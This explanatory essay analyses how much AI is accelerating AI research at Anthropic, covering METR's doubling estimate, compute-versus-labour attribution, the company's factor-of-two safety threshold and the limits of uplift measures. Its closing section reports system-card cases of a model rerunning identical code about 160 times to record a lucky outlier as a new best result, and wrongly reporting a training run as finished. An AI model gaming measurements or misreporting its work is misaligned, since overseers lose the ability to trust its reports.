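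ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + elasticity × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

They fitted this to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a different measure of compute, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about the best models as those models grow. Instead of raw computing power, they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero,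 faster researchers would not speed up progress unless they could also run more of these large experiments.

The same history can produce both results. In an invented example, a company keeps the same staff while compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and it ends up with 300 times as much research compute. Measured in raw compute, the elasticity is ln 300 ÷ ln 10 ≈ 2.5. But if its largest training runs have also grown 300-fold, it can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, and each costs 30 times as much relative to wages. Measured in these experiments, the elasticity is zero, because the number per employee hasn't changed despite the higher price.

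The disagreement is therefore about how large experiments need to be. The high estimate applies if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, and the low estimate applies if experiments have to grow in step with the models.

The statistics give some support to the low estimate, because accounting for training compute changed the result greatly, and it should have made no difference if raw compute were the right measure. But the data behind the low estimate are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They warn that this assumption could make the low estimate badly wrong.

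Even the figure for OpenAI is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that 90% of the company's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the regression if the true ratio had stayed constant, because the regression depends only on changes, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

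Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Variation | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Wages inferred from local pay levels | 2.77 | 0.13 |

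They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1 rather than above it. With a standard error of about 0.1, it is consistent with Cobb-Douglas. Pricing compute differently is enough to remove the evidence that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

The data have other weaknesses. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The data also describe how companies adjusted over a decade, whereas a company whose staff suddenly became four times as fast would have had no time to reorganise its research around scarce compute. The elasticity in the first few months could therefore be lower than any long-run estimate.

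Later work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with others, called their earlier findings inconclusive in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare the results. Using AI labour in place of people would make this cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

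The survey could help to estimate the exponents, but it would provide little information about the elasticity. With Greenblatt's weights, doubling labour makes research 1.38 times as fast if the elasticity is 0.5, 1.46 times if it is 1, and 1.52 times if it is 2.58. Few managers could tell these speeds apart. A question about ten times as much labour would distinguish the elasticities better, because research would be 2.0, 3.5 or 5.1 times as fast, but no manager has experienced such a change.

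### When compute grows too

All of these conversions assume that experiment compute stays fixed, but at real companies it doesn't. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster researchers give a company a strong incentive to buy proportionally more compute, because labour and compute are each of little use without the other. If both rise fourfold, Greenblatt's formula makes algorithmic progress 4 times as fast and overall progress 3 times as fast, compared with 1.76 times for overall progress when compute is fixed.

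How much of that extra gain is due to AI depends on how much compute the company would have bought anyway. According to Kwa, compute is tripling every year, which raises research input by a factor of 3^0.45 ≈ 1.6 a year even if labour stays the same. He calculates that increasing compute eightfold over two years, with a labour factor of 3.5, would make algorithmic progress 5.1 times as fast. But companies were already increasing compute quickly before AI helped much with research, and they needed that growth just to keep progress steady as ideas became harder to find. The 5.1 is therefore better read as growth in research input, because progress itself would speed up by less.

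### Working backwards from doubled progress

Forecasters can also start from an observed rate of progress and estimate how much labour it implies. Cotra does this with METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before.

1. Training compute accounts for some of the progress, so algorithmic progress must have more than doubled. Cotra puts it at perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then uses 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.
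2. She gives labour and experiment compute equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, so the labour factor is the square of this number, or about 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress has been using up the easier ideas for several months, so the same pace now takes more labour than it did at the start. Cotra's very uncertain guess for the current labour factor is 10.

Cotra means a serial factor, and she doubts that the company could have matched it by hiring any number of people.

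The calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration and that neither kind of compute grew faster than before. It also depends on the production function. With Greenblatt's exponents, the range of 4 to 9 becomes 3.5 to 7.4. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, no labour factor could make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. If compute limits research that tightly, something besides labour must have contributed to the doubling.

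Cotra notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement is loose, because even among the Cobb-Douglas versions above, 12 can correspond to overall progress that is 2.2 to 2.95 times faster.

### Why a faster pace may not last

In Bostrom's terms, labour is only one component of optimisation power, so multiplying it by 4 while experiment compute stays the same multiplies the optimisation power applied to algorithms by 2.14. Algorithmic progress also becomes 2.14 times as fast at first, because recalcitrance has not yet risen. Greenblatt states that his formula gives the pace at one moment and ignores diminishing returns.

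Past growth in research inputs gives a rough idea of how soon diminishing returns would matter. In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experiment compute roughly tripled each year while algorithms improved at a steady rate. On these figures, each year's worth of progress at that rate made further progress about three times as hard.

Now suppose that the labour factor jumps to 4 and stays there, while staff and compute go on tripling as before:

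| Time since the jump | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| 6 months | 1.45 | 1.30 |
| 1 year | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| 2 years | 1.06 | 1.04 |

The researchers remain four times as fast, but most of the acceleration disappears within a year. In the long run, algorithms are about eight months ahead of where they would have been and improve at the old rate.

Keeping overall progress at double its old pace is much harder. Algorithmic progress has to stay 2.5 times as fast, which makes new ideas 3^2.5 ≈ 16 times as hard to find after a year. The usual growth in staff and compute offsets a factor of 3, and uplift has to make up the rest. With an exponent of 0.55, this requires uplift to rise about 20-fold over the year. The required labour factor rises from 5.3 to 11 after three months, 24 after six, and more than 100 after a year.

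Cotra's guess of 10 is consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress for a few months. Nobody reports anything close to 100. If Anthropic's progress has been twice as fast for a whole year, then probably either something besides labour uplift helped sustain it, or the difficulty of finding new ideas grows more slowly than this calculation assumes.

Uplift does tend to rise as models improve, and if it rises fast enough, progress can keep accelerating without any outside growth in staff or compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and multiply three quantities:

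- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort (about 1)
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index (unknown)
- the number of points gained per unit rise in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency (about 6.5)

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so one more point has to raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

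To estimate the actual rise, Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave no uplift (a multiplier of 1) when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If the multiplier rose over those 16 points to 4, the figure from the staff survey, each point added about 9%. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but think it is getting stronger.

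The 9% treats the whole gain in labour as a gain in research effort, which biases it upward. With Greenblatt's exponent, a labour factor of 4 multiplies research effort by only 2.14, or about 5% per point. The 9% is also approximate, because the staff who reported the factor of 4 were using Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

The choice matters more with October's figure of 12. Spread over the same 16 points, it comes to 17% per point, which is above the threshold, if labour counts in full, and 9% after the conversion. Both percentages would be lower if the models staff were using by October scored higher than Opus 4.8.

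## Working out how much of an observed acceleration is due to AI

Forecasters can also start with the overall result, measuring whether a company's models are improving faster than they used to and then asking why. This avoids guessing how long work would have taken without AI. Identifying the cause is hard, though, because greater use of AI is only one of several changes at the leading companies between 2024 and 2026.

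METR tried to work out how much of an observed acceleration at Anthropic was due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

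According to METR's list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the information Anthropic provided included measurements from the main stages of training, the training compute used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, as Brinsa reports, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

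Anthropic also had the right to redact anything that was not already public. It said it redacted so much of METR's key evidence because the details could help other AI developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Outsiders can therefore examine part of the case for a faster pace, but very little of the case that AI caused it.

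### How much faster the models are improving

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks when it reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Many research decisions, such as which idea to pursue next, are not well-specified.

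The public part of the evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. For an unreleased model, the natural substitute for a release date is the date most Anthropic employees could start using it.

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
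| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in almost two. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions used to convert benchmark results into points.

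Those assumptions matter because points on such an index have no natural size. Suppose one model solves 50% of a benchmark's tasks, the next solves 60% and the one after that 70%. Whether the second step is as large as the first depends on how much harder the newly solved tasks are, and building the index requires an assumption about that. When METR varied the assumed spread of task difficulty, the growth ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the data alone cannot rule out a very small acceleration.

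Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have been more capable than their scores showed, in which case part of the later rise is an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

Tuning could also produce an apparent acceleration at Anthropic. If the company began training its models more heavily on problems like those in the index, their scores would rise faster than their usefulness, even if research had not sped up. METR based its overall judgement on other evidence as well as the index, but readers cannot see how much of that evidence is unaffected by this problem.

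A slow period before October 2025 would inflate the ratio too. For example, a company that normally gains 15 points a year might have gained only 12 a year during the baseline period. If it then gains 24 in a year, its pace is twice the baseline but only 1.6 times its normal rate. METR considers this a possible reason the later increase looks so large.

### One jump or a faster trend

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to rise clearly above Anthropic's old trend. In its April 2026 system card, Anthropic fitted one line to the scores before a chosen model and another to the scores from that model onwards. Growth went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, a ratio of 1.86. It went from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, a ratio of 4.28. The ratio depends heavily on a single point, since moving the break by one model more than doubles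 it.

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced about a week later, was only 1 point above the old trend, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. The public models were therefore consistent with an unchanged trend and one unusually good model. Mowshowitz was always sceptical of that reading. He considers it valid for the public data but argues that the newer internal models rule it out. Including them raised the growth ratio from about 1.7, in the system card for a Claude Haiku model, to METR's 1.9.

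The 5.8-point jump equals about five months of progress at the old trend in the Opus 4.7 analysis, which was about 13.6 points a year. A year at 1.9 times that rate requires 0.9 × 13.6 ≈ 12 points more than the old trend. If METR's index uses roughly the same scale, a single jump of this size would explain slightly less than half of that extra gain.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers four explanations for the jump: chance or catching up after a slow period, an unusually large training run, models getting better at working as agents, and researchers working faster. Only the last would be a sign that AI was speeding up its own development.

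Based on interviews with the people involved, Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card attributes the gains the company could identify to human research. Anthropic did not publish details of the discoveries, so outsiders could not judge how much AI had contributed.

The conclusion is also plausible on other grounds. Mythos Preview could not have contributed to the discoveries that led to it, so any help came from earlier models. Staff gave a median estimate that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. Even if that had been a true serial labour acceleration, overall progress would have been only about 1.3 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, well below the 1.86 times that Anthropic measured.

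But the interviews don't show that AI contributed little to the pace of research. A person can have the decisive idea after AI has written the code for twenty experiments, nineteen of which failed. AI would still have made the discovery come sooner. To measure this effect, the interviewers would have to ask how much later the same people would have made the discovery without AI. The answers would be guesses about time saved, and the developers in METR's first trial got such guesses badly wrong.

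Greenblatt suspected that pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, had also grown or improved. He guessed that Anthropic had used about 10^27 arithmetic operations to train Mythos Preview, which would be close to the long-run trend for leading models. In that case, training compute would explain the jump only if Anthropic's earlier models had been below the trend.

### More training compute and more staff

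A larger training run can improve a model even if researchers discover nothing new. But larger runs can explain an acceleration only if training compute has grown faster than before, because the earlier trend already includes the effect of steady growth.

Fast growth in spending is easy to mistake for acceleration. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This increase is consistent with a roughly constant annual growth rate. The totals also include the computers that serve customers, so they don't show how much went to training or experiments.

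METR saw Anthropic's internal figures for training compute. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This is METR's firmest statement about any of the causes.

Hiring is harder to dismiss as an explanation. One Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. If Anthropic had twice as many people as past growth would have produced, overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast, using Greenblatt's weights and raising headcount to the power of 0.7 to convert it into speed. For hiring alone to double the pace, Anthropic would have needed about 11 times as many people. Hiring could plausibly explain part of the acceleration, but it could explain all of it only if extra people are far more useful than assumed here.

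### METR's figure of 80%

METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration that remained in October 2026. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's contribution it would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR describes the 80% figure as subjective and substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share.

METR thinks that causes other than AI played a larger part in late 2025. AI could still help explain an acceleration that lasts a year. A discovery or a burst of hiring can improve models for a few months without keeping the pace high for that long, so something else would have to sustain it, and the AI available to staff improved a great deal over the same period.

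Some of the interviews support this account. One researcher said that some ideas used to go untested because coding each one took a day or two, and that staff now tried many more. But attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI also requires an estimate of how much those extra experiments improved the models. Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause of the current pace.

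### Experiment compute

If Anthropic added experiment compute to match its faster researchers, as Tadepalli expects, METR's 80% gives AI the credit for both.

The argument uses Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute:

1. Suppose AI multiplies labour by K while compute stays the same. Each additional unit of compute then yields K^0.55 times as much research as before, because researchers have more ideas waiting for a test.
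2. If compute still costs the same, it pays to buy more. The yield of an additional unit falls as the company buys, and returns to its old level when compute has also risen by a factor of K.
3. Research is then K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that AI's share of the acceleration falls to 44% (0.55 × 80%), with 36% attributed to experiment compute and the remaining 20% to everything else.

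METR's firm statement about training compute does not settle this question, since a company can test far more ideas without enlarging its final training runs. According to the summary, METR's only other statement on the subject was that it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can simply add more compute. One of the researchers METR interviewed described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", as one would expect if AI had removed the delay from coding and left compute as the scarce input.

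None of this shows how much experiment compute Anthropic added. Tadepalli infers the increase from what a sensible company would do. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, so METR may have considered experiment compute in the evidence it could not publish.

### What would have happened without AI

AI's share of the acceleration also depends on which factor the forecaster imagines removing. Suppose that, compared with what past trends would have produced, AI makes researchers four times as fast and the company gives them four times as much experiment compute. Research is then 4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 4 times as fast, an increase equal to 3 times the old pace.

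If the AI were removed but all the compute stayed, research would be 4^0.45 = 1.87 times as fast as before. The loss is 4 − 1.87 = 2.13, which is 71% of the increase from 1 to 4.

If the company bought the extra compute only because AI had given its researchers more to test, it would not have bought that compute without AI. Research would have stayed at its original level of 1, so AI accounts for all of the increase.

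A company might also have bought some of the compute anyway. Todd estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, which gives it more money for compute whether or not its own researchers use AI. The middle row of the table assumes that experiment compute would have doubled without AI.

| Experiment compute if researchers had no AI | Research without AI | AI's share of the increase | AI's share on a logarithmic scale |
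|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (held fixed) | 1.87 | 71% | 55% |
| 2 | 1.37 | 88% | 78% |
| 1 (responds fully) | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

Shares calculated as in the third column can add up to more than 100%, because each input makes the other more useful and both shares include the combined effect. Removing the extra compute but keeping the AI leaves research at 4^0.55 = 2.14, so by the same reasoning compute accounts for 1.86 ÷ 3 = 62% of the increase, on top of AI's 71%. Logarithmic shares, such as Tadepalli's 55% and 45%, avoid this double counting.

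METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% may therefore describe the same events. According to Barlark's summary, Tadepalli suggests that METR credited AI with the effects of the added compute because that compute became worthwhile only once AI arrived. If so, METR assumed that the compute would not have been added without AI, while Tadepalli held compute fixed.

An estimate of whether AI set off the acceleration should let compute change in response, while an estimate of how much faster AI has made researchers should hold compute at its actual level. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the rate of overall progress takes a labour factor of 5.3 if only labour changes. If compute rises in proportion, it takes a factor of only 2.5, because algorithmic progress is then 2.5 times as fast and overall progress is 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2 times as fast.

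That lower figure happens to equal Kwa's central estimate from code output. Cotra's guess of about 10 assumes that experiment compute did not speed up, so it would be too high if Tadepalli is right. But that would require experiment compute to reach 2.5 times the level that its usual growth would produce. If it had been growing fourfold a year, like Anthropic's total compute spending, it would have to grow tenfold over the year, partly by taking compute from training or customers.

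### Objections to the compute explanation

Tadepalli anticipates several replies, which Barlark summarises. The most serious is that each extra unit of compute may cost more than the last, because the company has to buy more chips or divert computing power from training and paying customers. The company would then stop adding compute sooner, and AI's share of the acceleration would be larger.

Greenblatt's formula shows how much larger. The next table assumes that AI and experiment compute together account for the whole acceleration, and that AI makes researchers four times as fast.

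| Rise in the cost of an additional unit when compute doubles | Experiment compute multiplied by | AI's share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 55% |
| 1.5-fold | 2.0 | 72% |
| 2-fold | 1.6 | 78% |
| 2.5-fold | 1.5 | 81% |
| 4-fold | 1.3 | 85% |

To reach METR's 80%, the cost of an additional unit of compute has to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling, which is also the figure in Barlark's summary. Chip scarcity alone probably wouldn't raise the cost that quickly, but it might rise that much if the company has no spare compute and has to take it from paying customers. If other causes account for their 20%, AI's share is still 0.72 × 80% ≈ 58% with only a 1.5-fold rise. So AI's share is below half only if other causes account for that 20% and the marginal cost of compute has also barely risen.

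The table uses a Cobb-Douglas production function. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than this assumes, the company has a stronger reason to increase both together. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would then stay below 75% even with a fourfold rise in cost.

Anthropic might also have been slow to move compute from other uses. For AI's share to be 80% at constant cost, the company would need to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe, arguing that leading AI companies think constantly about how to allocate compute.

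The remaining reply is that labour may matter far more than Greenblatt's weights imply. If labour had a weight of 0.9 and compute 0.1, AI's share would be 0.9 × 80% = 72%, close to METR's figure. Tadepalli counters by citing Epoch AI's estimates that companies spend less on research staff than on research compute. If budgets reflect what each input contributes, labour's weight should be below 0.55. A weight inferred from budgets may somewhat understate the effect of making staff faster, but 0.9 would still be extreme.

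### Anthropic's factor-of-two threshold

Anthropic's safety policy turns the question of attribution into a formal test. Cotra summarises the version that took effect in July 2026, in which progress counts as dramatically accelerated when two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
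- This is plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, and not to acceleration in compute or other inputs.

Both conditions leave room for judgement. METR compared growth with the rate over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slower than the fastest sustained rate. If AI sped up the company's researchers and the company responded by buying more compute, it is unclear whether the extra compute counts as part of the automation or as another input.

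Anthropic's estimates moved towards the threshold during 2026.

| Date and document | Estimate or statement |
|---|---|
| April, Mythos Preview system card | Less than 2 |
| August, public risk report | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August, private risk report | Just below 2, but plausibly above it |
| September, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| November, share prospectus | "may imminently meet" the threshold |

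In its public August report, Anthropic stated firmly that AI was making research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). But in the private version, the company's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

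METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators, using figures in the private report. METR thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. The interval around METR's own main estimate is 1.5 to 2.8, so whether the company falls above or below 2 depends on choices about baselines and benchmarks.

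METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The threshold is an early warning, so a company can meet it before its models can cause a catastrophe. By November Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had met both conditions.

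A strict reading of the second condition could change that verdict. If only AI's share of the increase counts, then

acceleration due to AI = 1 + AI's share × (observed acceleration − 1)

| Observed acceleration | With AI's share at 44% | With AI's share at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

On this reading, an observed doubling is not enough, whichever share is assumed. But the policy requires only that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI, and on Cotra's reading it is if AI is the main cause. A company that required AI alone to double the pace would get its warning later, possibly after AI had already set off a large increase in compute.

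### How forecasters used the estimates

METR's result surprised several people who forecast AI progress, including some at METR. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. That range includes the 1.18 that Greenblatt's formula gives for a serial labour acceleration of 1.55. An observed figure near 2 means that labour uplift was higher than 1.55, other inputs contributed more than expected, or the index overstates the change.

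Cotra thought the first of these was the main explanation. In her view, the report implies much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, and a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz places the current pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Neither conclusion follows from the doubling alone. If AI caused it, the pace might keep rising as the models improve, but if the cause was hiring or a one-off discovery, there is no reason to expect another doubling.

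METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year. But if much of the gain came from additional experiment compute, that forecast depends on whether Anthropic can keep adding it.

Tadepalli concludes that if experiment compute contributed a large part of the acceleration, limiting it would slow progress more than people who credit AI labour alone would expect. In the fourfold example, preventing the company from adding experiment compute would reduce the pace of research from 4 to 2.14, even if its researchers kept all their AI tools. This supports a proposal by the AI Futures Project to cap the compute that companies use for research and for training.

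Better data could settle part of the disagreement. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how it allocates its compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. It also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data. To test Tadepalli's argument, the evaluators would need yearly figures for experiment compute from before and after October 2025, to see whether experiment compute grew faster than its earlier trend.

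## Why gains for assisted researchers do not fix what AI can do alone

The staff figures of 4 and 12 and METR's estimate that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic all describe a company full of human researchers, so they don't measure what AI would achieve without people.

Uplift is therefore a property of people and AI working together, and very different AI systems can produce the same figure.

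### The delegation formula

Suppose a researcher hands over a share f of her former work to an AI that does it s times as fast as she would have. She does the rest at her old speed, and she and the AI take turns instead of working at the same time. A week's work now takes (1 − f) + f/s weeks, so

uplift = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is uplift on old tasks, because the mix of work stays the same. Time she spends instructing the AI and checking its output counts towards the share she keeps. At least three kinds of AI would give her an uplift of 4:

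| Share of work handed over | Speed of the AI on that work | Her time | AI's time | Could the AI work alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Instant | 25% of a week | None | No |
| 90% | 6 times hers | 10% of a week | 15% of a week | No |
| 100% | 4 times hers | None | 25% of a week | Yes |

Even a perfectly accurate answer of 4 would not show which of these she has.

An uplift of 4 requires the AI to take over at least 75% of the old work and do it at least 4 times as fast. An uplift of 12 requires it to take over at least 92%. So a high uplift on old tasks is good evidence that AI can do most of the work, but whether it can work alone depends on the remaining work.

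| Speed of the AI | 75% handed over | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 6 times | 2.7 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 6 |
| 30 times | 3.6 | 7.7 | 23 | 30 |
| Instant | 4 | 10 | 100 | No limit |

If the AI works instantly, increasing its share of the work from 90% to 99% raises uplift from 10 to 100, but the research still can't be done without the researcher. If the AI is only 6 times as fast as she is, increasing its share from 90% to 100% raises uplift only from 4 to 6, even though the AI can now do the research alone.

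Even the minimum shares no longer hold once people change what they work on. Suppose two lines of research are equally promising, and AI makes work on one 20 times as fast but doesn't help with the other. A researcher who keeps doing equal amounts of work on both has an uplift of 1.9. If she drops the second line, her value uplift can approach 20 until the good ideas in the first run out, even though the AI can't do half of what she used to do.

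In 2025, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applied the same arithmetic to the *AI 2027* scenario. If AI gives little help with activities that make up 1% of AI research, progress can be at most 100 times as fast. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* replied that the scenario defines its milestones by the AI's weakest relevant ability. For example, a "superhuman coder" has to beat every research engineer at every pure engineering task, so there is no remaining 1% of that work where the AI gives little help. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the critic conceded that he had misunderstood some of the milestones but still found the very high speedups hard to accept.

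The reply also shows that the delegation formula stops applying when AI does all of the work. If the AI works instantly, the formula divides by zero. At any finite speed, it gives the speed of one AI, but there is no longer a researcher's week to measure. The pace of research then depends on how many copies of the AI run, how fast they are, and how much experiment compute they share.

### Shares of credit do not add up

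If people with AI produce four times as much as people without it, taking the AI away loses three quarters of the output. Taking the people away might lose all of it. These losses can't be read as shares of the optimisation power, because AI would then supply 75% and people as much as 100%. The fourfold gain therefore doesn't show that the company is past Bostrom's crossover, as a 75% share would.

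Cotra gives the example of farming in a post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. Harvests would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, and they would fall by 100% without people, because combine harvesters can't run a farm by themselves. The two losses add up to more than 100% because each input makes the other more useful.

Cotra uses such losses to define three milestones for a field of work. AI is adequate once it can make any progress at all without people. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would speed up progress. Computers have reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner adds nothing. She counts AI research as fully automated when a leading company could fire its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%.

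The next table applies these definitions to an uplift of 4, treated as the gain in a company's whole research output. People alone produce 1, and people with AI produce 4.

| Output of AI alone | Loss from removing AI | Loss from removing people | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 100% | None |
| 0.4 | 75% | 90% | Adequacy |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | On the edge of parity |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | On the edge of full automation |
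| 5 | 75% | None (output rises by 25%) | Supremacy |

Removing AI causes the same loss in every row. That loss is AI's share of the credit only if AI alone would produce 3. AI reaches parity when it produces as much alone as people do alone, whatever the uplift is.

Cotra thinks that AI research has not reached adequacy. She expects that teams of AI agents would get stuck if they replaced all the people, and that progress would stop within weeks. She isn't certain, since agents can already run for a long time, instruct other agents and leave notes for one another.

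The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to divide credit so that the shares do add up. It averages what each party adds when it joins first and when it joins second. If AI produces nothing alone, it adds 0 when it joins first and 3 when it joins second, so its share of the joint output of 4 is 1.5 ÷ 4 = 37.5%. If AI alone produces as much as people alone, its share is 50%. The calculation therefore requires knowing what AI produces alone, which an uplift study doesn't measure.

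Improvements in AI can feed back into research even if AI does not supply most of the optimisation power. If output equals people's contribution multiplied by AI's, doubling AI's contribution doubles the output, even though neither could produce anything alone. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a survey of how much AI helps in total does not measure how strong this feedback is.

### What people supply

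The measured gain includes at least five human contributions: choosing the problem, picking the tasks that suit AI, correcting the AI midway, noticing wrong results, and knowing the organisation.

Anthropic describes how its engineers choose more of their own problems as they gain experience. A new engineer might be asked to fix a broken export button, and a more experienced one to find out why a network slows down under heavy load. Senior staff decide what the team should build next quarter. By mid-2026, Claude could often find its own method, but staff still set the goals.

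People also learn which tasks to keep away from AI. Suppose AI can do six of a project's ten tasks. A researcher hands over those six and sees the AI succeed every time. Working alone, the AI would have to do all ten and could not finish. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) argued that AI does well on very large programming tasks partly because they are easy to split up and delegate. The commenter expected less impressive results on work that would be hard to hand to a huge team of people who knew little about the project.

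Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes several examples of correction. In one, a user asked whether a piece of code was necessary. The model said no, then said yes just as confidently. A single test could settle the question, but the model ran it only when the user asked. The test showed that the first answer was right.

In another session, the model reported that a training run had finished. When the user doubted this, the model found that it had mistaken the target for the progress so far. In a third case, the model was asked to make a program faster and ended by running about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded one outlier as a new best result. A person reading the log can see that nothing improved, but an AI that based its next experiment on that result would be relying on noise.

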